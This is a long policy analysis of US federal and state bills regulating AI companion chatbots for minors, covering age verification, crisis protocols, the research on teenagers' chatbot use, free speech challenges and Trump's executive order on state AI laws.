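An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user. It must also do at least one of three things:

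- persistently suggest affection for the user or attachment to them;
- engage in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures; or
- keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

Anyone who wanted to use a companion would need an account and have to prove that they were an adult. On the day the law took effect, companies would freeze existing companion accounts until their owners proved this. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. A company could rely on a government ID, a bank's record of the user's age, or age information that an app store or a device's operating system already holds. The last option would let a company use the age checks that Utah and Texas want app stores to make.

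The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions even with a parent's permission, whereas most state laws on social media and app stores leave the decision to parents. Hawley treats companions more like pornography, which a parent cannot authorise a website to show a child.

Other parts of the bill apply to all chatbots. A chatbot would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that it is not human, and could not claim to be a person or a licensed professional such as a therapist. It would also have to tell users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

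The two new crimes cover all chatbots too. The first would apply to a company that offers the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or shows them certain erotic material. The second concerns a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out serious violence. Each offence carries a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison term. The recklessness standard would make a company's internal monitoring important evidence. If OpenAI's systems did flag hundreds of Adam Raine's messages, a prosecutor could use the flags to argue that the company had ignored a known danger.

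The US attorney general could seek civil penalties of up to $250,000 for each breach of the rules on age checks, disclosures and companions. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a breach but could not collect those penalties. The bill does not contain a private right of action, although Thayer says it does, so families would still have to sue under state law, as Garcia and the Raines did. The bill would leave in place any state law that protects chatbot users at least as well as it does.

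### What changed before the committee vote

The *GUARD Act* (2025), as Hawley introduced it, reached much further. The committee's version covers fewer products and raises the fines.

| | Introduced, October 2025 | Approved, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| AI companion | A humanlike chatbot whose design encourages emotional interaction, companionship or "therapeutic communication" | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets a further condition |
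| Reminder that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Sexual content offence | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that "poses a risk" of soliciting minors | Offering a chatbot that engages minors or shows them erotic material |
| Suicide and violence offence | Encouraging or promoting suicide or violence, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
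| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney general's powers | Subpoenas and any necessary regulations | Only regulations that stay within the act's express terms |

The change to age checks matters most. The original bill would have required adults to prove their age before using any general chatbot, but the revised bill applies the rule only to AI companions. Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, still reported after the vote that all chatbots would have to verify users' ages.

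The committee's version also dropped the words "design" and "develop" from the crimes, so a company that builds a model and supplies it for someone else's companion app would face less legal risk than the company that runs the app. The attorney general could not use the act to regulate "the development, deployment, or general operation" of AI systems beyond the obligations it lists. The bill's supporters thus ruled out using this child safety law against other dangers from AI. Hawley has a separate bill on the risks of the most capable models.

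Much still depends on whether ChatGPT is a companion, and a court could rule either way. OpenAI presents it mainly as an assistant, and most people use it for practical tasks. But the Raines say it became Adam's closest confidant, and a chatbot can meet the Act's definition by simulating emotional interaction and engaging with what a user confides.

If ChatGPT counts as an AI companion, OpenAI would have to check every user's age and shut out minors, including those who want help with algebra. That would undo most of the committee's narrowing in practice. If it doesn't count, the ban would not have covered the chatbot in the Raines' case, one of the two that gave rise to the bill, and only the criminal provisions would apply to that case. OpenAI might also make ChatGPT less warm to stay outside the definition. That could reduce dependence, but it could also mean colder replies to distressed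 teenagers.

The day after Hawley introduced the bill, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November 2025. A federal ban would mostly require what the company had already decided to do, but it would also bind competitors, including smaller apps with less of a reputation to protect.

### Sponsors and opponents

Hawley's first Republican co-sponsor was Katie Britt of Alabama. Democrats Richard Blumenthal, Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly joined them. By May 2026 the bill had twenty sponsors (seven Republicans and thirteen Democrats), according to *GUARD Act* (2025), the bill's page on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. The Republicans who joined later were Blackburn, Lee, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

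Lee's support is the most surprising, because he had voted against KOSA. But the GUARD Act leaves officials less discretion than KOSA's duty of care, because it sets an age limit, lists ways to check users' ages and restricts the attorney general's power to add rules. Cruz did not sponsor the bill, but he sits on the committee and did not vote against it.

Most of the organised opposition came from outside the Republican Party. When Hawley introduced the bill, the Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology trade group, said Congress should prefer transparency and limits on manipulative design to bans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the original age checks a surveillance mandate. Large technology companies have been less direct, at least in the states. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies there have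 tried to shape chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's Republican chairman, reported the bill to the Senate on 11 May, and Bill Sponsor showed it on the calendar that month with no vote. Nothing suggests that it has moved since. In November the proposed annual defence bill included a separate child safety bill by Hawley and Durbin, which would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The GUARD Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

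A unanimous committee vote is therefore weaker evidence of support than it sounds. Senators risked nothing by voting for the bill in front of grieving parents, and leaders of both parties could then decline to give it floor time. The sponsors also had to compete with other bills on the same subject.

### Cruz's bill and two others

Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act two days before the Judiciary Committee voted on Hawley's bill. His co-sponsors were Schatz, Republican John Curtis of Utah, and Democrat Adam Schiff of California. Cruz's bill relies mainly on parental authority, while Hawley's relies mainly on a ban.

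Under the *CHATBOT Act* (2026), as Cruz introduced it, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. A teenager would need a parent's consent, and the parent could also choose a family account for them. With that consent, a teenager could still use a romantic AI companion. Family accounts would let parents read every conversation, decide how long the chatbot remembers what a child tells it, and get an alert if the child tries to bypass the controls. The most protective settings would be on by default.

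The CHATBOT Act does not require age verification. Its rules apply when a company knows, or reasonably should know, that a user is a minor. Unlike Hawley's bill, it covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, so Meta could argue that it does not cover a chatbot inside Instagram.

Cruz had spent much of 2025 trying to suspend state AI laws, but his chatbot bill would override state law only where the two conflict and would let states give children more protection. He seems to have accepted that a child safety bill with broad preemption would lose the support it needed from senators and pro-family groups.

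The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version by voice vote on 5 August, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Companies would now also have to make reasonable efforts to keep chatbots from showing minors obscene material or materially assisting suicide. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, quotes Cruz as saying that companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if there is a family account, tell the parent.

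The CHATBOT Act brought together conservatives who had disagreed about the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the American Principles Project, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and Concerned Women for America among its supporters, along with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also work on the risks of advanced AI, backed it too. Pro-family groups did not require a ban before supporting a bill.

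Curtis and Schiff announced the *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) on 23 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The bill does not ban companions either, but it is the most demanding of the bills in most other respects. Companies would have to treat every user as a child until age estimation technology or a signal from an app store or operating system showed otherwise.

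Before making a chatbot available to children, the company would have to assess the risks, put safeguards in place and publish its findings. It would have to repeat the assessment every year and before major updates, and undergo independent audits. The bill would bar a company from knowingly or recklessly letting a chatbot tell a child that it is conscious, encourage secrecy from parents, discourage breaks, or act out a relationship that materially interferes with the child's real ones. The last prohibition could cover much of what a companion app does, but a regulator would have to prove the interference, which Hawley's ban does not require.

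Senator Curtis's office says Cruz added several ideas from the SAFE KIDS Act to the amended CHATBOT Act. Curtis has sponsored both, so he may think the Cruz bill is more likely to become law.

The fourth bill comes from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who had introduced another chatbot bill in September 2025. The Kim-Husted bill would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). It would therefore regulate how chatbots behave with minors but leave the product available.

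### Research on minors and companions

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions vary, largely because surveys use different questions. Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Common Sense Media report *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. Of these, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third of the users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. Common Sense Media campaigns to keep minors off these products, though an independent research organisation ran the survey.

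The Pew Research Center, which takes no position on legislation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers that autumn. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* reported that 64 per cent used any chatbot and 9 per cent used Character.AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a follow-up from the same survey, reported that 12 per cent had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot and 16 per cent had used one for casual conversation.

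Pew's figures are probably the better guide to how many minors rely on a chatbot as a friend, because Pew asked about particular products and uses. The 72 per cent figure includes teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity. Even so, 12 per cent of American teenagers is well over two million people, and many of them presumably use ChatGPT or another general assistant, which a law limited to dedicated companion apps would not cover.

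Some young people value this kind of help. McBain and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 for *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. About 13 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93 per cent of those called it helpful. Their ratings are weak evidence that the advice was sound, but they suggest that a ban would take away something many of these users want.

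Tests of the products give better support for treating companions separately. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use. General assistants responded appropriately 83 per cent of the time and companions 22 per cent. Assistants referred the supposed teenager to outside help in 73 per cent of conversations and companions in 11 per cent.

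The tests used short, scripted exchanges, whereas Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT went on for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The results are therefore better evidence of companions' weaknesses than of general assistants' safety. AI products have also changed a good deal since the tests.

None of this research shows that companions cause suicide, self-harm or loneliness in minors. Lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion, so heavy use could accompany poor mental health even if the chatbot had no effect. To establish cause, researchers would need to follow the same young people over time, and ideally assign some of them to use a companion and others not to. An ethics board would be reluctant to approve assigning at-risk teenagers to use one.

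The most closely related experiment involved adults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more ended the study lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so the random assignment does not show that longer use made them lonelier.

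The lawsuits, by contrast, contain months of messages from a few children who died, and nothing about the many who used the same products without harm. They are good evidence that a chatbot can respond dangerously to a child in crisis, but they don't establish how often this happens or what would have happened to the child otherwise.

### Free speech, privacy and breadth

The lack of causal evidence could matter in court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion held that games are protected speech and that minors have speech rights. It rejected California's research because the studies found correlations and did not prove that games made children aggressive. A judge applying strict scrutiny could reject the surveys on AI companions for the same reason.

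The GUARD Act is also stricter than the California law, which let parents buy the games for their children. The Act's supporters can't rely heavily on the Supreme Court's 2025 pornography decision either, since an affectionate conversation is usually not obscene, even for a child. The criminal provision on sexual content is easier to defend, and so is the requirement that a chatbot disclose that it is an AI.

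Hawley and his co-sponsors anticipated a court challenge. They declared in the bill's findings that protecting children from unaccountable companions is "a compelling governmental interest", which strict scrutiny requires, and the committee added a clause that would preserve the rest of the act if a court struck down one part. They could also argue, as Garcia did, that the law regulates a product's design. Conway's ruling helps them a little, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, and appeals judges doubted Utah's similar argument for its social media law.

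At the committee vote, Hawley answered critics mainly in moral terms, telling colleagues that "No amount of profit justifies" the harm to families. That is a fair reply to a company that complains about lost revenue, but it does not address the objection of an adult who wants to talk to an AI companion without showing identification.

Adults have good reason to worry about that requirement, because people tell AI companions things they would not tell a friend, and the bill would tie those conversations to an account and a proof of age. In October 2025 Discord, a messaging service, disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. The GUARD Act would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit, delete it when they no longer need it and not share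 it. Companies would also be responsible for contractors they hire to check ages. These rules would reduce the damage from a breach, but documents could still be exposed before a company deletes them.

As introduced, Cruz's bill does not require age verification. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* misdescribes the legal requirement when it argues that verification would become a precondition for access. The prediction is still plausible, because a company that could face penalties for failing to realise that a user was 15 may decide that checking everyone is safer.

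*The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) makes EFF's case against Cruz's bill, with an appeal to family diversity that many conservatives would recognise. The objection applies more strongly to the GUARD Act, because Cruz's bill would at least let parents relax the default settings, while Hawley's would overrule a mother who thought a companion was helping her isolated son practise conversation.

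Ambrose objects that blanket bans cut children off from useful tools, and she urges legislators to target documented harms without a "moral panic". The GUARD Act's definition of a companion partly supports her objection. A chatbot that plays a historical figure in a long-running classroom story might count as a companion if pupils grew attached to it, and so might one that clinicians designed for anxious teenagers. The SAFE KIDS Act allows a chatbot to treat a child's mental health if federal regulators oversee it as a medical device. The GUARD Act has no such exception, even for a product backed by good evidence.

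## State chatbot laws for minors, 2025 and 2026

While the federal bills waited for floor votes, states passed at least twenty chatbot laws in 2025 and 2026. States with Republican-controlled governments passed eight of them. Most of the laws require a chatbot to identify itself as AI, respond to talk of suicide with a referral for help and keep sexual content away from minors. Republican and Democratic states disagree more about who may enforce these rules and how much of a companion chatbot's ordinary behaviour to regulate.

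### Counts by party

Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* is probably the fullest public list of bills on chatbots and minors. The list, which the consumer advocacy group updated on 23 June 2026, has 88 entries, nearly all from 2026. The table sorts them by the party that held both the governorship and the legislature. The counts of laws also include some that the list omits and some that came later.

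| | Republican-led states | Democratic-led states | Divided states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills on Public Citizen's list | 37 | 33 | 18 |
| Laws enacted in 2025 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Laws enacted in 2026 (at least) | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Nebraska counts as Republican-led here, although its single chamber is officially nonpartisan.

In 2025, the Republican states of New Hampshire and Utah and the Democratic states of California, Maine and New York passed chatbot laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). In 2026, among Republican states, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska passed one law each and Tennessee passed two. Democratic states had also passed six by the end of June, in Colorado, Connecticut, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington.

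Democratic states then took the lead. Hawaii's law was in force by September, when Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) published *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. California passed a second, stricter law that month, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. New York followed in October, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

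Sponsorship is more evenly split between the parties. In March, Gluck and Fryc (2026), who track chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, listed ten that had passed at least one chamber and were still pending. Three had Democratic lead sponsors, three had Republican ones, and the other four came from committees or had no party listed. Most bills failed regardless of which party was in power, including Florida's SB 482 and Utah's HB 286. Arizona's Republican legislature passed one, but Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it in June, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

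Other trackers give different totals, mainly because they define the subject differently. By mid-March Gluck and Fryc had found 98 bills in 34 states that explicitly defined or targeted chatbots. A later version of their tracker, Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), lists nearly 126 in 37 states. Ambrose still cited nearly 100 in August, which was probably out of date. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) gives a much larger total of 464 bills since 2025. That figure comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures and includes bills on AI in areas such as healthcare.

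Counts of laws also vary for more minor reasons. MultiState, a firm that monitors state legislation, wrote in June that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws in 2026, but it named only eleven, including California, whose law dated from 2025. Public Citizen includes Tennessee, which MultiState leaves out, but omits Rhode Island and New Hampshire, even though New Hampshire's law is entirely about children. AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) explains that Nebraska's chatbot bill has two numbers because legislators attached it to a bill on farm data. They passed it 49 to 0.

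### What the laws require

California's SB 243 set the pattern for many later bills. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The week he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a broader bill that would have restricted children's access to AI companions. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that technology groups had lobbied hard on both bills and largely got what they wanted.

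SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is not human, maintain a protocol for mental health crises, block sexual content for minors and prompt them to take breaks, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). All twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compare have some version of the disclosure rule. California, Idaho and Nebraska require a reminder every three hours for minors, while Georgia and Iowa require one every three hours for all users. Washington and Connecticut require one every hour for minors. These notices cost companies very little, but they may not do much for teenagers who already know that their chatbot friend is software.

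All twelve laws require companies to have a crisis protocol for detecting when a user talks about suicide or self-harm and referring that person to help, such as the national 988 crisis line. A law that requires only referrals might have changed little for Adam Raine, because by OpenAI's account ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. Oregon's law also requires "additional intervention", based on clinical practice, for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. Georgia and Colorado also require companies to escalate repeated or severe cases.

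New Hampshire's HB 143 instead creates criminal and civil liability for the owner or operator of a chatbot that encourages a child to imminently engage in sexually explicit conduct, illegal drug or alcohol use, self-harm or violent crime. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, quotes the law's list of verbs, which runs from "facilitate" to "recommend". The law specifies what a chatbot must not do to a child but leaves the company to work out how to prevent it.

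Most of the other laws also require companies to limit emotional manipulation of minors, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. Many require tools that let parents manage privacy settings and screen time. California's second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, goes further by limiting the time minors can spend with a chatbot and requiring the operator to alert parents when the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

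Few states require age checks. Neither SB 243 nor New Hampshire's law does, and most of the 2026 laws apply their rules for minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, a user's age. Georgia and Colorado require companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Texas went further in 2025 with HB 581, which requires age verification on websites that offer the public a tool for creating sexual material harmful to minors. That law is modeled on the state's age checks for pornography sites.

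Bans on companion chatbots for minors are rarer still, and Democratic states passed the nearest equivalents to Hawley's GUARD Act. New York banned companion chatbots for minors on social media platforms in 2026, according to Public Citizen. Connecticut forbids a company to offer a minor a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Almost any chatbot can give a bad answer, so a strict reading of the law would come close to a ban.

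The table compares SB 243 with three laws from Republican-led states. The enforcement entries are based on Gluck and Fryc's March tracker, which covered Georgia's and Idaho's bills before they became law.

| | California SB 243 | Georgia SB 540 | Idaho S 1297 | New Hampshire HB 143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in scope | Humanlike, able to sustain a relationship | Humanlike, able to sustain a relationship | Public services that mainly simulate conversation | Chatbots that interact with children |
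| Reminder that it is AI | Every three hours for minors | Every three hours for everyone | Every three hours for minors | None |
| Talk of suicide | Crisis referral | Crisis referral and escalation | Crisis referral | Liability if the chatbot encourages it |
| Age check | None | Estimation, where the risk of sexual content justifies it | None | None |
| Who can enforce it | Injured users | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and injured users |

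### A 15-year-old in distress

Suppose a 15-year-old who has used a general-purpose chatbot for homework starts telling it every night how lonely she is. The company's legal duties to her depend heavily on which state she lives in.

In California, a company would first have to decide whether SB 243 covers its product. The law's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, regardless of how the company markets them. An assistant that remembers a user and responds warmly probably qualifies, although the company could argue that the exemption for business tools applies.

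If SB 243 applies, the company must make clear to the user that she is talking to AI. If it knows she is a minor, it must also remind her every three hours, suggest a break and keep sexual content out of the conversation. If she mentions wanting to hurt herself, it must refer her to a crisis service, but loneliness alone does not require a referral. SB 243 does not require the company to find out her age or tell her parents anything, though SB 1119 would require it to alert them to a threat of self-harm. If a violation of SB 243 injured her, her family could sue.

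Republican state senator Jason Anavitarte sponsored Georgia's law, which takes effect in 2027. The law also focuses on chatbots that sustain relationships, and MultiState notes that most such laws exempt virtual assistants, so a company could reasonably argue that the law does not cover its general-purpose product. If it lost that argument, it would have to do somewhat more for her than SB 243 requires. It would have to send her the three-hour reminders whether or not it knew her age. It would also have to offer privacy tools, take steps against some manipulative features, and escalate her case if she kept bringing up suicide. At least in the version that Gluck and Fryc tracked, her family could not sue under the statute and would depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

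New Hampshire's law, also Republican-sponsored, requires nothing of chatbot companies in advance. A company's chatbot could hold affectionate conversations with a minor for months without a reminder or a crisis protocol. But if the chatbot encouraged imminent self-harm, the company could face prosecution and a lawsuit from the minor's family.

Such a case could depend on the word "imminently". Sewell Setzer's chatbot urged him to "come home", and a prosecutor would have had to persuade a jury that this meant suicide. Of the three, New Hampshire offers the strongest remedy when a chatbot gives a plainly dangerous answer but the weakest protection against dependence, which may be the more common problem for a lonely teenager.

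The question of scope is easier to settle under Idaho's law. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that the laws in Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Colorado cover any publicly available conversational service that primarily simulates human conversation, whether or not it acts as a companion. The 15-year-old's assistant would almost certainly be covered if the company offered it as a separate product.

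### How Republican and Democratic laws differ

Party control predicts little about a state's rules on disclosure or crisis referrals, but more about enforcement. California, Oregon and Washington let injured people sue, and New Hampshire is the only Republican-led state that clearly does the same. Georgia, Idaho and Iowa left enforcement to their attorneys general, as did Utah in a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. However, Democratic-led Hawaii, Maine and New York also relied on attorneys general in the laws or bills that Gluck and Fryc tracked.

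Utah's Republicans had let parents sue under their app store law. Republican legislators apparently support that right less when the defendant is a chatbot company, although industry lobbying may explain part of the change.

Democratic laws also tend to regulate more of a companion chatbot's behaviour. Public Citizen sorts measures by whether they protect minors only from extreme harms, such as encouragement of suicide, or also from manipulative features. It puts Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the first group. The second includes Washington's law and the bills that became SB 1119 and, most likely, New York's October law. Georgia falls in between. The categories reflect the views of Public Citizen, which wants stronger laws and offers its own model bill, but they match the difference between requiring a crisis referral and limiting how long a child can chat.

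One of Tennessee's two chatbot laws makes it unlawful to train a chatbot to be manipulative, according to Public Citizen. The law therefore regulates how a company builds its product, which Hawley's committee took care to avoid when it narrowed the GUARD Act.

The most distinctively conservative idea, a parent's right to decide, has done badly. Twelve bills on Public Citizen's list would have restricted manipulative features unless a parent consented. Nine came from Republican-led states, among them Florida, Louisiana, Missouri, Oklahoma and South Carolina. None became law. Republican legislators who wanted to regulate chatbots instead passed rules on what companies must do, much as Democrats did, and dropped the consent requirement that had been central to their social media and app store laws.

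### Google and the wording of the bills

Bills in red and blue states are similar partly because they share a text. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six closely resembled Oregon's new law but differed from it in ways that favoured companies.

Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. The exemption could cover a chatbot inside a search engine or a social media app, so Google and Meta stood to gain more than a company whose only product is a chatbot. The six bills also restricted lawsuits, and the tightest restrictions left all enforcement to the attorney general. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, warned that some attorneys general lack the staff and money for the job.

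The bills specified when a company must treat a user as a child. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Arizona's protected only minors who held an account, so a child using a free service without logging in might have had no additional protection. The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to Hawaii's wording, arguing that companies would have to collect more data on all users to know who was a minor.

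Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its role in drafting them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators on individual provisions. McQue reported similar efforts by companies to win exemptions.

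This evidence shows influence more clearly than authorship. Legislators often copy one another, and the six bills could have taken most of their common structure from Oregon's law. But they also share changes that are not in that law, and those probably came from a common source. Google is a plausible source because of its interest in the exemption for embedded chatbots, but no document that Transformer describes shows who wrote the words.

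Five of the six bills became law, and only Arizona's failed. Nebraska's had seemed likely to die in committee before legislators combined it with the farm data bill. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who wanted a stronger bill in Hawaii, feared that such laws would let legislators "feel like they did their job" while children remained unprotected. His concern is reasonable, because legislatures seldom return quickly to a subject they think they have dealt with. California and New York did return within a year or so, however, and OpenAI backed California's stricter law, SB 1119, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". So not all companies want the weakest law. OpenAI sells its chatbot mainly as a separate product, which gave it less use for the exemption that helped Google.

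### The dispute over a patchwork

Opponents of state regulation say these laws form a confusing patchwork. David Sacks described "fifty states going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 AI bills. The Institute for Family Studies, which helped fight the moratorium, tested that claim in Hayden's April 2026 study.

Hayden collected 276 state laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 that address AI in some way, leaving out those on self-driving vehicles. He used public data on state legislation, mostly from the National Conference of State Legislatures and MultiState. He sorted the laws by subject, sometimes placing one in several categories. The sample includes 82 laws on deepfakes and 43 on budgets, but only ten on chatbots, from eight states.

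Only 33 of the 276 laws, or 12 per cent, had rules specifically for those who develop or deploy AI. Twelve states had passed them, and Hayden notes that only a few of those states were Republican. He concludes that states share concerns, which he summarises as inquiry, humanity, transparency, safety and accountability.

The study also includes a separate figure of 12 per cent, which is the share of the AI bills states considered in 2025 that became law (136 of 1,136). These numbers come from MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), which found that 26 of the 136 laws, or 19 per cent, placed mandates on private developers or deployers. Hayden found a somewhat lower share over three years.

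Other trackers give different totals for 2025 but a similar picture. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gave a higher count, 144 laws out of 1,208 bills. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked only bills that could affect private companies and found 210, about 20 of which had passed. Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted far more laws, 219, and calculated that 62 per cent came from states Trump had won. Republican states have evidently passed many AI laws, but mostly on matters such as deepfakes, education and government use.

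Hayden is therefore right that a count of bills greatly exaggerates the problem, but his percentage has a similar weakness. Adding budget items and study committees to the total makes the share of laws that regulate companies look small, but it does not make those laws easier to comply with. One strict California law can change a product nationwide. His five themes are also so broad that two incompatible laws could both fit them. The study ends in 2025, just before most of the chatbot laws passed.

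Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, takes the opposite view and warns that the growing number of chatbot bills could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. Her evidence for the patchwork is a count of bills, so it has the same flaw as Sacks's. Most of the laws that passed left out two of the measures she fears most, universal age checks and bans, and many included measures she recommends, such as provisions addressing children's conversations about suicide. California's time limits, which she also opposes, and New York's ban on social media companions support her case better.

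The lawyers who advise companies on compliance give more useful evidence than either side. Eichen and Leong found the chatbot laws "more alike than they are different". Where the laws differ only in strictness, a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. A chatbot that reminds adults every three hours and minors every hour would satisfy every reminder schedule that MultiState lists. This would be a nuisance for a start-up, but it would not require a different schedule for each state.

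Differing definitions of a chatbot cause more trouble, because the same product may fall under one state's law and outside another's. They are the main reason Gluck and Fryc see "an emerging regulatory patchwork." Connecticut's law is also difficult because a company cannot easily prove that its chatbot is incapable of a harmful conversation. A cautious company would keep minors off the product altogether, and would then need a way to identify them. Hayden is therefore mostly right about what the chatbot laws require, but his critics have a point about which products must comply.

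He calls federal preemption a normal part of American government but objects to the broad version that technology companies have sought. As an alternative, he cites Blackburn's draft AI bill, which would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. In May his institute endorsed the GUARD Act on similar grounds. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Emerging AI Policy Consensus* (2026) presents the GUARD Act as an extension of laws that states had already enacted, with stronger safeguards. That description is generous, because the act's central provision is a ban on AI companions for everyone under 18, which no Republican-led state had adopted.

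## The White House exemption for child safety laws and Utah's HB 286

On 11 December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order against them. His advisers assured conservatives that it would not affect child safety laws. Two months later the White House opposed HB 286, a Republican bill in Utah that would have made large AI companies publish plans for protecting children, and the bill died in March 2026. HB 286 also dealt with frontier risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI models. The White House probably objected more to those provisions than to the ones about children.

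### What the order provides for

A president cannot cancel a state law, so Trump told federal officials to pressure states instead. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register, sets out his policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework".

Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this policy. The order suggests legal grounds for these challenges, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it.

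The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category is relevant to Utah because HB 286 was mainly a disclosure bill.

States on the list would lose part of their money from the broadband programme that Cruz had tried to use in June, though not the part for building networks. Trump also told federal agencies to see whether they could attach conditions to other grants. To qualify, a state would have to not pass a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, agree not to enforce it while receiving the money. The commerce secretary's list covers only existing laws, but this condition gave legislators a reason to worry about bills they had not yet passed.

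Finally, Trump asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the only part of the order that exempts child safety. The draft may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state AI laws on "child safety protections" (a term the order does not define), data centre infrastructure, or state governments' own use of AI.

### What Sacks promised

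The order's sections on lawsuits, funding and the list of onerous laws contain no exemption for child safety. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes the whole order, argues in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that the White House could easily have included one. The text supports that reading. The attorney general could legally sue over a state's chatbot law even after Sacks sent Congress a bill that would leave that law in place.

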